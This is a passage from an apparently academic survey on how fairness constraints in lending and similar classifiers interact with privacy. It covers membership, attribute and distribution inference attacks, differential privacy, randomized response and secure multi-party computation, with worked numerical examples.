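Two further studies examine privacy and fairness but don't measure whether an attacker can learn a person's sensitive attribute. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, study membership inference, where an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, learning that someone is in a dataset for predicting reoffending reveals that they have a criminal record.

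Their attacker measures how badly the model predicts each person's outcome, since models tend to predict better for people in their training data. The attacker uses a different cut-off for each combination of group and outcome, and must already know the person's sensitive attribute to do so, so the attribute is not what the attack reveals.

In a simulation with 2,500 records, the reductions method raised the attack's accuracy on the most disadvantaged subgroup from 61.8% to 69.2%. This seems to have happened because the model had to do better on that small, hard-to-predict subgroup to equalize error rates, and it did so partly by memorizing individual records. Its accuracy on the subgroup's training records rose from about 50% to 79%, but its accuracy on new records rose only from 42% to 54%.

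The reported risk levels may be too high, because Chang and Shokri chose the cut-offs that worked best in hindsight and this subgroup had only about 50 records. Even a useless attack would have looked somewhat successful. But this applies to both models, so it doesn't explain the increase as easily. The attack on the disadvantaged subgroup also became more accurate in all five tests on real data, by 2 to 11 percentage points. The largest rise, from 71.1% to 81.8%, was in law school records with race as the attribute.

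Chang and Shokri use "disadvantaged" to mean the subgroup that the model predicts worst when groups are compared among people with the same outcome. Judging by the group sizes, this subgroup in the law school data was white students with a negative outcome, who made up 2.7% of the records.

Tian and colleagues, by contrast, found that fair models were less vulnerable to ordinary membership attacks. On the CelebA photographs, the attack's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 53.2%. The two studies used different models and fairness methods, and they also measured risk differently. Tian and colleagues averaged over everyone, whereas Chang and Shokri measured risk by subgroup, and the vulnerable subgroup in their simulation made up 2% of the records. When each subgroup is weighted by its size, the average risk in that simulation rose by only about 0.2 points, so an average could hide a large increase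 for a few people.

Chang and Shokri also tested the group-aware correction by Hardt and colleagues, which reduced the risk. The attack's accuracy on the disadvantaged subgroup was 63.9% for the ordinary model, 68.8% with the reductions method and 55% with the correction. The correction made predictions worse for the other group rather than better for this subgroup, cutting accuracy on the other group's members with negative outcomes from about 86% to 48%. Leveling down in this way can protect the privacy of training subjects, but the same loss of accuracy makes decisions worse.

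Memorization also affects the bound on attribute inference, because a model that is fair on its training data may not be fair to new people. In the simulation, the reductions method cut the error-rate gap to 0.1 points on the training data, but the gap was 27.5 points on new records. A lender that relies on fairness to hide its applicants' groups therefore has to measure the gap on recent applicants.

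In June 2026, Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, examined a different secret: the make-up of the training data as a whole. The attacker wants to know, for example, whether a developer trained a model on men or on women. The proposed defence takes the finished model and trains it further on the other group, with a penalty for violating equalized odds. It also mixes in some of the original data so that the model does not forget the first group. Naidu proves that

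attacker's advantage ≤ equalized-odds gap · W.

The advantage is 0 if the model's behaviour is equally likely under both explanations and 1 if the behaviour shows which one is correct. W measures how much the group makeup of the two possible training sets differs among people with the same outcome. W is 1 when each set contains only one group.

In the experiments, the attacker compared the model's accuracy on the two groups. The defence reduced the difference in five of six tests, for example from 14.3 to 2.5 percentage points for sex in census income data. The exception was race in COMPAS, where the difference rose from 2.0 to 3.4 points, still below the study's ten-point threshold for detectability.

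The bound does not fully cover this attack because it limits the difference in the share of positive predictions, while the attacker used the difference in accuracy. The accuracy difference can persist under equalized odds if the groups have different outcomes. The defence also changes what is left to hide, since after the extra training the model has learned from both groups and the remaining secret is which group came first. Naidu points out that the result does not contradict Chang and Shokri, because hiding the make-up of a dataset is different from hiding who is in it.

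### Why the findings differ

The next table sets out what each study tested. Its last row gives the result derived for the worked example.

| Study | Secret | Whose | What the attacker sees | Is the attribute an input? | Effect of the fairness constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aalmoes and colleagues | Attribute | New cases | Decision or score | No | Demographic parity reduces the attack to chance |
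| Tian and colleagues | Attribute | Not stated | Scores or internal features, from one model or both | No | Less risk from one model, more from both |
| Tian and colleagues | Membership | Training subjects | Scores from one model or both | No | Less risk from one model, more from both |
| Ferry and colleagues, reductions | Attribute | Training subjects | Features, outcomes and decisions, and that the model is fair | No | More risk |
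| Ferry and colleagues, thresholds | Attribute | Training subjects | The same | Yes | More risk |
| Chang and Shokri, reductions | Membership | Training subjects | Prediction error, group and outcome | Not stated | More risk for the disadvantaged subgroup |
| Chang and Shokri, correction | Membership | Training subjects | The same | Yes | Less risk |
| Naidu | Make-up of the data | Training subjects as a whole | Accuracy on each group | Not stated | Less risk in five of six tests |
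| Worked example | Attribute | New cases | Base and final decisions | Yes | Certainty about one sixth of group 1 |

Much of the disagreement between the studies disappears when the rows are read separately. Fairness constraints make single outputs less informative about the sensitive attribute, so they help against attackers who see little else. They help less, or do harm, when the attacker can combine the outputs with an older model, a large set of records or the knowledge that the model is fair. The studies also used different data and fairness methods, so the comparison is incomplete.

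The column on inputs matters most for choosing between group-aware and group-blind rules, because a group-aware rule adds a risk to the new applicant. Attacks on training subjects affect both kinds of rule, so they are a reason to protect the training data whichever rule the lender chooses.

None of these five studies measures that added risk. It follows from theory, but almost no one has measured how often attackers could exploit it in realistic systems.

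The thresholds experiment by Ferry and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They describe the models they attack as not using the attribute at prediction time, but ThresholdOptimizer requires it. The first two columns of their results therefore show roughly how much group-aware decisions help an attacker who already knows people's features and outcomes. With demographic parity, the decisions added 2.5 points for race, 0.6 for sex and nothing for age group. They added nothing with the other three criteria. Attacks on the group-blind models gave almost the same results with and without the decisions.

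This suggests that the average leak is small, but some people could still be seriously exposed. The attack targeted people in the training data, the attacker did not have the model's underlying scores, and the study reports only average accuracy, which can hide a leak like the one in the worked example.

A more direct test would need only modest changes. Ferry and colleagues had set aside a third of each dataset to check how well the models worked on new people. Researchers could run the attack on this third twice, once giving the attacker only the base scores and once adding the final decisions. They could report the results separately for people whose decisions the thresholds had changed.

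## Adding noise to the attribute

A lender can add random noise to the training procedure, which protects past applicants, or to a new applicant's answer, which protects that applicant. Papers describe both as differential privacy with some value of ε, so a new applicant can't tell from the term "differentially private" whether a fair classifier's guarantee covers them. Researchers call the guarantee local differential privacy when each person adds the noise before handing over the data.

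### Noisy counts in the equalized-odds correction

Jagielski and colleagues designed two algorithms that protect the sensitive attributes in the training data. The simpler one is a private version of the equalized-odds correction, which depends on those attributes only through the proportions of past applicants with each combination of base decision, group and outcome. It has four steps:

1. Train the base classifier on the features and outcomes, without the attribute.
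2. Calculate the proportions. With two groups, there are eight.
3. Add a random number to each proportion, drawn from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero) with scale 2/(mε), where m is the number of records.
4. Solve the correction's linear program with the noisy proportions, slightly widening the permitted gap between groups to allow for the noise.

The scale of the noise reflects how much one person can change the proportions. Changing one person's group lowers one proportion by 1/m and raises another by 1/m, for a total change of 2/m. Anything the lender later calculates from the noisy proportions has the same privacy guarantee. Privacy researchers call this the post-processing property, which is unrelated to fairness post-processing.

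Let |A| be the number of groups and γ the permitted gap in error rates. With probability at least 1 − β, the private correction satisfies

extra error ≤ 24|A| · ln(4|A|/β) / (mε)

gap in error rates ≤ γ + 8 · ln(4|A|/β) / (sε − 4 · ln(4|A|/β)).

Here, s is the number of people in the smallest combination of group and outcome, such as would-be defaulters in group 1. The extra error is measured against the same correction without noise, which is not always the best possible fair rule. Both bounds tighten as the dataset grows, but the fairness bound depends on s rather than the dataset's total size.

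The worked example with groups 1 and 2 has 2,000 people, with 500 in each combination. With ε = 1 and β = 0.05, the bounds are 12.2 percentage points for the extra error and 8.5 points for the gap. These are worst cases, and the real effect would usually be much smaller because the noise changes each of the eight counts by about two people on average. With 100,000 records in the same proportions, the bounds fall to 0.24 and 0.16 points. The bounds do not apply if any combination has 20 people or fewer.

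The lender still uses a new applicant's true group to choose among the four probabilities in the finished correction, so this noise does not protect that applicant.

### The private learner and auditor

The other algorithm is a private, group-blind version of the reductions method, which Jagielski and colleagues describe as a game of T rounds. In each round, an "auditor" measures violations of equalized odds and sets penalties for them that total at most B. A "learner" then finds the classifier with the lowest sum of errors and penalties.

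To make the game private, the algorithm adds Laplace noise to every measurement of unfairness. The learner also chooses its classifier at random, with better classifiers exponentially more likely. Every round reveals a little about the training data, so all T rounds must share one privacy budget, and each round's ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Running more rounds can always bring the non-private algorithm closer to the best fair rule, but in the private version it also increases the noise in each round and can make the result worse.

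The guarantees are

extra error ≤ 2ν

gap in error rates ≤ γ + (1 + 2ν)/B,

where, leaving out logarithmic factors,

ν ≈ (B / q) · √(|A| · d / (mε)).

Here q is the share of records in the smallest combination of group and outcome, and d measures how flexible the classifiers are. The extra error is measured against the best fair rule, a more demanding standard than the one for noisy counts. The error also shrinks more slowly, since halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much.

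The choice of B creates a conflict only when a developer wants privacy, accuracy and fairness together. Because ν is proportional to B, the term 2ν/B does not depend on B. A larger B therefore reduces the gap only through the term 1/B, while the bound on the error grows in proportion to B.

### How protecting past applicants favours asking new ones

Jagielski and colleagues found that this conflict nearly disappears if the classifiers may use the sensitive attribute at prediction time. Their result covers only equal false positive rates, and the available classifiers must include rules that accept everyone in one group and nobody else. The bound on the gap then becomes

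γ + 2ν / (B − (|A| − 1)),

so the term 1/B is gone. With two groups, the developer can set B = 2. A group-blind rule would need B = 20 to bring 1/B down to 0.05, which makes the bound on its extra error about ten times as large.

The likely reason is that a rule with access to the attribute can always cancel a gap directly by accepting slightly more people from one group. This reduces accuracy by a limited amount, so a small penalty is enough to make it worthwhile. A group-blind rule may have no way to cancel the gap with so little loss of accuracy.

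The same paper illustrates the difference with a constructed example in which a lender can only reject everyone, use a helpful group-blind rule whose false positive rates differ by g between groups, or randomly mix the two. To keep the gap within γ, the lender can use the helpful rule at most a fraction γ/g of the time. Changing one person's group changes g by about 1/m. When g is close to γ, this changes the fraction, and with it the lowest achievable error, by about 1/(γm). If the lender can also mix in rules that accept only one group, the lowest error changes by at most about 1/m. With a permitted gap of one percentage point (γ = 0.01), the group-blind error is about 100 times as sensitive to one person's attribute, and hiding that attribute requires correspondingly more noise.

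The experiment gave a similar result. It used about 2,000 records describing American communities to predict which had high rates of violent crime. The noisy-count correction achieved good combinations of accuracy and fairness at meaningful levels of privacy, but the learner and auditor did not. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that going without the attribute at prediction time may be "extremely burdensome" when the dataset is small and the training must be private. They expect larger datasets to solve the problem, since ten copies of the same records would give the same results at one tenth of the ε.

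The two privacy aims therefore conflict. A lender with few records that wants to protect past applicants has a reason to ask every new applicant for their group. It is uncertain how strong that reason is, because the theory mostly compares upper bounds and the constructed example concerns estimating the lowest possible error, not every way of training a model. A lender with hundreds of thousands of records may face little conflict.

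### Later methods with private training

Later methods have to accept approximate fairness. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains why. A rule that is fair on one dataset may be unfair on another that differs in a single record. If a private algorithm can output this rule for the first dataset, differential privacy (with δ = 0) requires that it can also output the rule for the second. So no such algorithm can guarantee fairness on its training data with certainty, unless it only makes constant predictions. The usual solution is to guarantee a small fairness gap with high probability.

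Several of these methods need the attribute of every new case. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2024), in *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications*, start with a privately trained classifier for each group and add noise to the two acceptance rates. They then move both rates to the midpoint by randomly rejecting some accepted people in the group with the higher rate and randomly accepting some rejected people in the other. Any rule that achieves demographic parity must change at least as many decisions, measured by adding the shares changed in the two groups.

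This kind of privacy does little to protect new applicants, as the worked example shows. The base classifier accepts 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. Moving both rates to 45% means rejecting one in ten of the accepted people in group 1 and accepting one in twelve of the rejected people in group 2, or 50 people in each group. Anyone who has both the base and final decisions can tell with certainty which group each of these 100 people belongs to, because only people in group 1 go from accepted to rejected and only people in group 2 go from rejected to accepted. Private training would change the two fractions slightly, but not this pattern.

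On the Adult census data with ε = 3, the method reached 77.6% accuracy and a demographic parity gap of 0.7 points. An earlier private method had a gap of 1.8 points at nearly the same accuracy. Both methods are only slightly more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, which is right for about 76% of people in this dataset.

Xian and colleagues' method handles numerical predictions, such as a student's expected grade average. It divides the range of predictions into bins, adds noise to the number of people from each group in each bin, and works out how to shift each group's predictions towards a common distribution. Using more bins gives finer predictions but leaves fewer people in each, so the noise matters more. Privacy has little effect as long as the number of records is well above the number of bins times the number of groups, divided by ε². With 36 bins and four groups,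 that threshold is 144 records at ε = 1 but 14,400 at ε = 0.1. This matches their results on about 15,000 law school records, where privacy made little difference until ε fell to 0.1 or the number of bins became very large.

*Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) extends private post-processing to predictions with more than two classes. The method trains a model privately on one set of people, then fits a correction for demographic parity on N others, without needing their outcomes. Each person is in only one of the two sets, so the overall ε is the larger of the two steps' values, not their sum. The expected parity gap exceeds its target by at most a constant times log(N)/√N, which is close to the best known rate without privacy. On the Adult dataset, the private version stayed close to the non-private one at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. But the correction needs the new person's group,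 and Say and colleagues leave a version that doesn't need it as a "challenging open direction".

*Where to Intervene?*, a benchmark from July 2026, also favours post-processing when training is private. It compared the stages at which a developer can correct models trained on synthetic records generated with differential privacy. A high-quality generator followed by post-processing gave the best combinations of fairness and accuracy. One of the two methods it recommends is the equalized-odds correction, which needs every new person's attribute, so private training again gives developers a reason to collect it.

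### Randomized response for the new applicant

Protecting the applicant requires noise in their own attribute. The standard method is randomized response, which *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) traces to a survey technique that Warner published in 1965. A person in group a sends a report Z, which is true with probability

π = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1),

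where k is the number of groups. Otherwise, the report names one of the other groups at random. At ε = 1, a report is true with probability 0.731 if there are two groups, but only 0.405 if there are five.

The resulting decision has the same privacy guarantee as the report. Suppose the lender computes the decision D from the features x, the report Z and a random number unrelated to the applicant's group. Then

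Pr(d | x, a) = Σ_z Pr(Z = z | a) · Pr(d | x, z).

Changing the applicant's group from a to a′ changes each Pr(Z = z | a) by a factor of at most e^ε, and nothing else in the sum depends on the group. Therefore

Pr(d | x, a) ≤ e^ε · Pr(d | x, a′).

If an observer already knows the applicant's features, seeing the decision can change their odds that the applicant belongs to one group rather than another by at most a factor of e^ε. The same limit applies to someone who steals the report itself. As with any differential privacy guarantee, the limit does not cover what the features already reveal.

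Companies already add noise to sensitive attributes when measuring fairness across groups, where errors in individual reports largely average out. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a production system that includes this method.

### Why a rule that looks fair in the reports can be unfair

Mozannar and colleagues show that if a lender treats the noisy reports as true groups and fits the usual correction to them, the corrected model can satisfy equalized odds between the reported groups and still violate it between the true ones.

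This happens in the worked example at ε = 1. Each reported group mixes people from both true groups, so the lender measures true positive rates of 74.6% and 65.4% instead of 80% and 60%. It therefore fits a correction that is too weak. Among people who report group 1, the correction rejects 13.5% of those originally accepted and accepts 3.4% of those originally rejected. Both reported groups now have a true positive rate of 65.4% and a false positive rate of 20%, so an audit based on the reports would find no unfairness. But in the true groups, the true positive rates are 72.6% for group 1 and 58.2% for group 2, so the correction has only reduced the gap from 20 points to 14.4.

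The problem comes from using the reported attribute in the decision. Mozannar and colleagues prove that a rule that uses only the features satisfies equalized odds or demographic parity exactly between the reported groups if and only if it does so between the true groups. If such a rule has a small gap between the reported groups, the gap between the true groups can still be larger.

The solution has two steps, each using half of the data. In the first, the developer uses the reductions method to train a classifier on the features, with the reports in place of the true groups. This classifier may still be unfair to new people, especially if the model is flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the data. In the second, the developer fits a correction that uses the reports but equalizes error rates between the true groups.

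The second step works because the developer knows how often reports are false. From this, the developer can recover the base classifier's error rates in the true groups. The same knowledge shows how a correction based on reports will affect each true group. If p(ŷ, z) is the chance of approval after base decision ŷ and report z, then with two groups, a person who truly belongs to group a is approved with probability

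π · p(ŷ, a) + (1 − π) · p(ŷ, other group).

This is linear in the unknown probabilities, so the developer can still find the best correction with a linear program. The base classifier must not use the report, or the developer could not recover its true error rates this way.

Noise in the reports also makes it harder to fit the correction. The bound on the remaining unfairness is proportional to C²/√n, where n is the number of records and C = e^ε/(e^ε − 1) for two groups. When ε is small, C is about 1/ε, so halving ε requires about 16 times as many records to keep the same bound. In an experiment on the Adult dataset with sex as the attribute, the two-step rule was fairer than the first step alone at every privacy level tested, but less accurate.

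As an alternative to randomized response, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, look for the noise that most weakens the link between reported group and outcome in the training data. With two groups of unequal size, members of the larger group should report either group with equal probability, and members of the smaller group should report truthfully with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2, which is 0.816 at ε = 1. In the two-step method on law school data, this noise gave smaller gaps than randomized response at similar accuracy for most values of ε. The results on Adult were mixed.

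In their comparison with other kinds of noise, the models were trained on noisy attributes but made predictions from the true attributes of the test cases. Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023), in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, did the same, and contrasted this with Mozannar and colleagues' approach of adding noise to each new case. Arcolezi and colleagues found that the noise slightly improved fairness and hardly affected accuracy. Such results are little evidence of how much accuracy or fairness would be lost by protecting new applicants, because the predictions used their true attributes.

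### The worked example with noisy reports

At ε = 1, the second step can produce a rule that is fair between the true groups in the worked example. The lender leaves people who report group 2 alone. Let u be the chance that it rejects an accepted person who reports group 1, and v the chance that it accepts a rejected one. The true error rates are

| | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
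| Group 1 | 0.8(1 − 0.731u) + 0.2(0.731v) | 0.2(1 − 0.731u) + 0.8(0.731v) |
| Group 2 | 0.6(1 − 0.269u) + 0.4(0.269v) | 0.2(1 − 0.269u) + 0.8(0.269v) |

The false positive rates are equal only if v = u/4. Substituting this into the true positive rates gives

0.8 − 0.548u = 0.6 − 0.134u,

so u = 0.483 and v = 0.121. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 53.5% and a false positive rate of 20%. Accuracy is 66.8%, compared with 70% when the lender knows everyone's true group. If both kinds of error cost the same, no other rule based on these reports and the base decisions satisfies equalized odds at a lower cost.

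An observer who knows both the base and final decisions learns much less than before:

| Base decision | Final decision | People in group 1 | People in group 2 | Chance of group 1 | Chance without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 323 | 348 | 48% | 48% |
| Accept | Reject | 177 | 52 | 77% | 100% |
| Reject | Accept | 44 | 19 | 69% | 100% |
| Reject | Reject | 456 | 581 | 44% | 44% |

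If an observer starts with even odds, a reversed decision raises the probability of group 1 to 73.1%. The table shows 77% and 69% because the base decision is also weak evidence about the group. To someone who knows the base decision, the final decision now leaks 0.028 bits about the group, down from 0.083.

The number of people whose decisions are reversed rises from 167 to 292, and 71 of them are in group 2, whose decisions the original correction did not change. Each group also has about 32 fewer deserving people accepted than under the original correction, so group 2 is now worse off than with no correction.

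The next table repeats the calculation for other values of ε. The second column is also the probability that a person whose decision was reversed is in group 1, assuming a prior probability of 50%.

| ε | Chance that a report is true | Accepted people reporting group 1 whom the lender rejects | True positive rate in both groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 71.9% | 46.4% | 63.2% |
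| 1 | 73.1% | 48.3% | 53.5% | 66.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 33.3% | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 29.0% | 59.3% | 69.7% |
| No noise | 100% | 26.7% | 60.0% | 70.0% |

At ε = 0.405, the rule accepts 20% of the people who report group 1, whatever the base classifier decided. As ε approaches 0, the decisions become random for everyone.

More data would not reduce these losses. Noise in the training statistics becomes negligible as the number of records grows, but a new applicant's report at ε = 1 is false 27% of the time, no matter how many past applicants the lender has studied. The same value of ε can therefore cause almost no loss when it protects the training data but a large loss when it protects the applicant's report.

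The lender could produce the same decisions by collecting true groups and reversing 35.3% of acceptances in group 1 and 13.0% in group 2, with matching rates for rejections. Outside observers would learn no more than they do from the noisy version. The noisy reports add protection against the lender itself and anyone who gets into its logs, backups or appeals files, because the lender does not have the true attribute.

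Noise also makes it harder to target a correction at a small group. If group 1 were 10% of applicants, then at ε = 1 only 23% of the people who reported group 1 would belong to it, so a correction meant for that group would mostly affect other people.

### Fresh noise and fixed reports

The privacy guarantee weakens each time a person sends a new report. Arcolezi and colleagues explain that a report with privacy level ε₁ followed by an independent report with level ε₂ has a combined level of ε₁ + ε₂. Ten independent reports at ε = 1 each therefore have a combined level of ε = 10, which is a very weak guarantee.

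The noise averages out across one person's reports just as it does across people. If someone sends three fresh reports at ε = 1 and all of them name group 1, an observer who started with even odds can be 95% sure that the person is in group 1. After eleven fresh reports, the group a person has named most often is the true one for 95% of people. Someone who sees only the decisions learns more slowly, but the evidence still accumulates. For example, if the base classifier always accepts a person, the lender rejects them 35% of the time if they are in group 1 and 13% of the time if they are in group 2.

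A fixed report avoids this. The person draws the noise once and gives the same answer in every application. All later decisions depend on the true group only through that one report, so the observer's odds on the true group can change by a factor of at most e^ε, however many decisions the observer sees. The observer may eventually work out the reported group, but the report is true with probability only 0.731.

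This protection depends on a person giving every lender the same noisy report. If they draw new noise for each of two lenders and the lenders share their data, the combined guarantee weakens from ε to 2ε. Each additional attribute reported also uses part of the privacy budget. Arcolezi and colleagues compare dividing ε equally between attributes with giving more of it to attributes with more possible values. If ε = 1 covers both sex and a choice of five racial groups, an equal division makes the report of sex true 62% of the time and the report of race 29%.

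The applicant must also be unable to draw again. Otherwise, people in the worked example would have a reason to keep drawing until the reported group was 2, because acceptances for that group always stand. A trusted program would have to make the draw and store the result.

A fixed report also puts the same people at a disadvantage every time they apply. About 27% of people in group 2 would be wrongly reported as group 1. Whenever the base classifier accepted one of them, the lender would reject them with probability 0.483, but it would never reverse an acceptance for someone in group 2 with the same features and a correct report. Drawing new noise for each application would give everyone in group 2 the same 13% chance of losing each acceptance, but their privacy would weaken with every application.

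## Keeping the attribute hidden while computing with it

A lender can try to calculate with the exact attribute without being able to read it, instead of adding noise. The lender can leave the attribute with another organisation, or use cryptography to split each value into pieces that are meaningless on their own.

### Trusted third parties and compliance teams

In 2017, Veale and Binns proposed that a highly trusted third party hold people's sensitive attributes and help a company build a fair model from its other data. Kilbertus and colleagues object that people still have to disclose the attribute to the third party, where hackers could steal it, and that the company has to show the third party its model, which it may regard as a trade secret. *Enabling responsible access to demographic data for algorithmic bias detection* (2022), a blog post from the British government unit RTAU, still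 names such "data intermediaries" as one of two approaches worth exploring for bias monitoring.

Financial companies often have a similar separation internally, where a compliance team holds data on race and sex for audits and the model developers cannot see it. Before choosing a model, the developers can ask the compliance team how fair each candidate is. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) shows that the answers can reveal the attributes.

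### What fairness queries reveal

Suppose a compliance team knows the groups of the 2,000 people in the worked example. The base classifier accepts 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, a gap of 10 percentage points. A developer makes a second model that differs only in accepting one woman whom the base classifier rejected. She is in group 1 if the gap rises to 10.1 points and in group 2 if it falls to 9.9. The second model is almost exactly as accurate as the base classifier, so asking the team for its gap need not look suspicious.

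Repeating this for everyone takes about as many queries as there are people. If one group is small, compressed sensing needs far fewer. The developer creates many variants of one model by adding small random amounts to its scores, and asks for the gap in each. Each answer gives an equation that links the known scores to people's unknown groups. The developer then looks for the solution that puts the fewest people in the smaller group. The number of queries grows roughly as N₀ · log(n/N₀), where n is the number of people and N₀ is the size of the smaller group.

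Hamman and colleagues tested the attack on records from the Adult census data, about a tenth of them from Black people and the rest from white people. With 100 people, the attack reached a balanced accuracy of 63% after 25 queries and revealed everyone's race after 40. With 1,000 people, revealing everyone's race took 400 queries.

Reporting only the size of the gap, and not which group it favours, does not prevent the attack. The developer can still sort people into two groups, and then needs to know only one person's race to label both groups.

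The proposed defence, Attribute-Conceal, adds random noise to each answer. The standard method, Laplace noise, must add enough noise for the worst possible dataset, in which one group is so small that a single person can change the gap by half. Attribute-Conceal uses the actual group sizes, so it can often add less noise. The table gives the results for 100 people and 40 queries.

| ε | Average error, Attribute-Conceal | Average error, Laplace noise | Attack accuracy, Attribute-Conceal | Attack accuracy, Laplace noise |
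|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.07 points | 2.8 points | 67% | 47% |
| 10 | 1.2 points | 23.7 points | 49% | 43% |
| 5 | 7.8 points | 66.0 points | 55% | 57% |

At ε = 10, the attack does no better than guessing, and the compliance team's answers remain useful. However, the errors in those answers are much smaller than the paper's formula implies. With ten people in the smaller group, 40 queries and ε = 10, the formula implies that half the answers would be off by more than 800 percentage points, although the gap cannot exceed 100. The experiment therefore seems to have used less noise than the stated ε requires. It shows that an error of about one point can defeat this attack, but it doesn't guarantee protection against all attacks.

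Limiting the number of queries helps to protect the group as a whole, but two queries are enough to expose one person.

### Adding up values that nobody can read

Kilbertus and colleagues use secure multi-party computation to avoid relying on a single trusted holder. In this method, several parties compute a result from inputs that none of them reveals to the others. The protocol starts with additive secret sharing. To share a value z between a lender and a regulator, the applicant's browser picks a random number r, sends r to the regulator and sends z − r to the lender. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number q, as hours do on a clock. The protocol uses q = 2⁶⁴, but q = 100 is enough to show how it works.

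Let z be 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2. An applicant in group 1 draws the random number r = 63. The regulator receives 63, and the lender receives 1 − 63 = −62, which wraps around to 38 (modulo 100). The lender learns nothing about z from this number, because an applicant in group 2 who drew 62 would also have sent 38, and both draws are equally likely. Adding the two shares gives 101, which wraps around to 1, the value of z.

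The lender and the regulator can also count the members of group 1 without finding out who they are:

| Applicant | z | Lender's share | Regulator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 38 | 63 |
| Second | 0 | 91 | 9 |
| Third | 1 | 15 | 86 |
| Total, after wrapping around | 2 | 44 | 58 |

Each party adds up its own column, and they combine only the totals. Here, 44 + 58 = 102, which wraps around to 2. Multiplying a hidden value by a number both parties know is just as easy, because each party multiplies its own share by that number.

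Multiplying two hidden values x and y requires communication. The parties prepare shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. They then reveal only e = x − a and f = y − b, which look random, and use the identity

xy = ef + e·b + f·a + c.

Each party can calculate its share of the right-hand side on its own. Every multiplication uses up one set of prepared numbers, but the parties can generate these before any applicant's data arrive.

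### Training and checking a model on hidden attributes

The system has three kinds of participants: users, a modeler (here the lender) and a regulator with a duty to promote fairness. Users always split their sensitive attribute between the lender and the regulator. The system can then perform three tasks:

- **Certification:** The regulator receives the users' features and outcomes, and the lender enters its model as a hidden input. The protocol checks whether the groups' acceptance rates are similar enough. If they are, the regulator receives a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, from which it cannot reconstruct the model.
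- **Training:** The lender receives the features and outcomes, and the protocol trains a model that satisfies the fairness limit. Only the lender sees the finished model.
- **Decision verification:** An applicant who suspects that the lender has switched to a different model can complain to the regulator. The protocol compares the lender's model with the certified fingerprint and recalculates the decision. This catches a switch only if it changed the decision of someone who complains.

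Kilbertus and colleagues timed the first two tasks on a laptop, using logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. The times don't include preparing random numbers.

| Data | Training records | Certification | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 512 | 0.25 seconds | 1 minute |
| COMPAS | 4,096 | 0.29 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Adult | 16,384 | 0.80 seconds | 43 minutes |
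| Bank marketing | 32,768 | 0.83 seconds | 51 minutes |
| Police stops | 65,536 | 0.77 seconds | 111 minutes |

Training takes thousands of times longer than on readable data, but a lender has to do it only occasionally. Secrecy reduced accuracy only slightly, with the training technique staying within 4 percentage points of a standard method on every dataset.

The privacy guarantee assumes that the lender and the regulator follow the protocol and do not collude. If they combined their shares, they could read every applicant's attribute, and so could a hacker who broke into both. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that the regulator has no incentive to collude, but applicants cannot check whether it does.

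*Co-designing for Compliance* uses the same kind of sharing to monitor a recruitment platform, but a third party first receives each candidate's actual answer, splits it into shares and immediately deletes the original. Candidates therefore have to trust that party when it collects their answers. The third party also creates shares of a dummy value for everyone who declines to answer, to hide who took part.

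Kilbertus and colleagues train group-blind models to avoid direct discrimination, so a new applicant's attribute plays no part in the decision. Verifying a decision also requires only the applicant's features. Their system therefore solves the privacy problem of training and auditing, but it was not designed to supply the attribute to a group-aware rule.

### Using a hidden attribute in every decision

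A group-aware lender would have to run a protocol for each applicant. Jagielski and colleagues accept that a lender and a regulator could use such a protocol once to train a model, but write that it "probably is not feasible" to keep using one to make decisions. Judging by the calculation itself, though, it may be feasible.

If the lender knows the applicant's features, it can work out in the open what it would decide if she were in group 1 (D₁) and if she were in group 2 (D₂). It shares these two answers with the regulator. The final decision is then

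D = D₂ + z · (D₁ − D₂).

Only z is hidden, so each party multiplies its share by a known number, and they add the results. With the earlier thresholds of 0.5 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 2, an applicant who scored 0.45 has D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1, so D = 1 − z. Using the shares from the earlier example, the lender calculates 1 − 38, which wraps around to 63, and the regulator calculates −63, which wraps around to 37. The sum is 100, which wraps around to 0, so the lender rejects her. An applicant who scored 0.7 passes both thresholds, so the lender does not need the attribute.

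The randomized correction from the worked example takes slightly more work. If the base classifier accepts someone, the decision is

D = 1 − z · (1 − b),

where b is a random bit that equals 1 with probability 0.733. This needs one multiplication of two hidden values, so the parties exchange one round of messages before they combine the result. With a delay of 20 milliseconds each time, the whole calculation would take less than a tenth of a second. The parties can prepare the random bits in advance.

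The lender must not know the random draw. If it did, it would know when an acceptance would stand in group 2 but not in group 1, and the final decision would then reveal the applicant's group either way. In the worked example, this would reveal the group of 313 people with certainty, compared with 167 when the draw is hidden.

The same approach works for BiasGuard and for separate models for each group. The lender runs the rule once for each possible value of the attribute, and the protocol selects the output that matches the applicant's value. With five groups, this takes five ordinary predictions and one hidden selection.

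A demonstration also suggests that the computing required is manageable. The monitoring system in *Co-designing for Compliance* processed 1.78 million applications in about 46 minutes, or roughly 640 a second, on a cluster of up to 12 machines. It calculated group statistics in a batch, where many records can share each exchange of messages, so the result does not show how quickly the system could decide one case.

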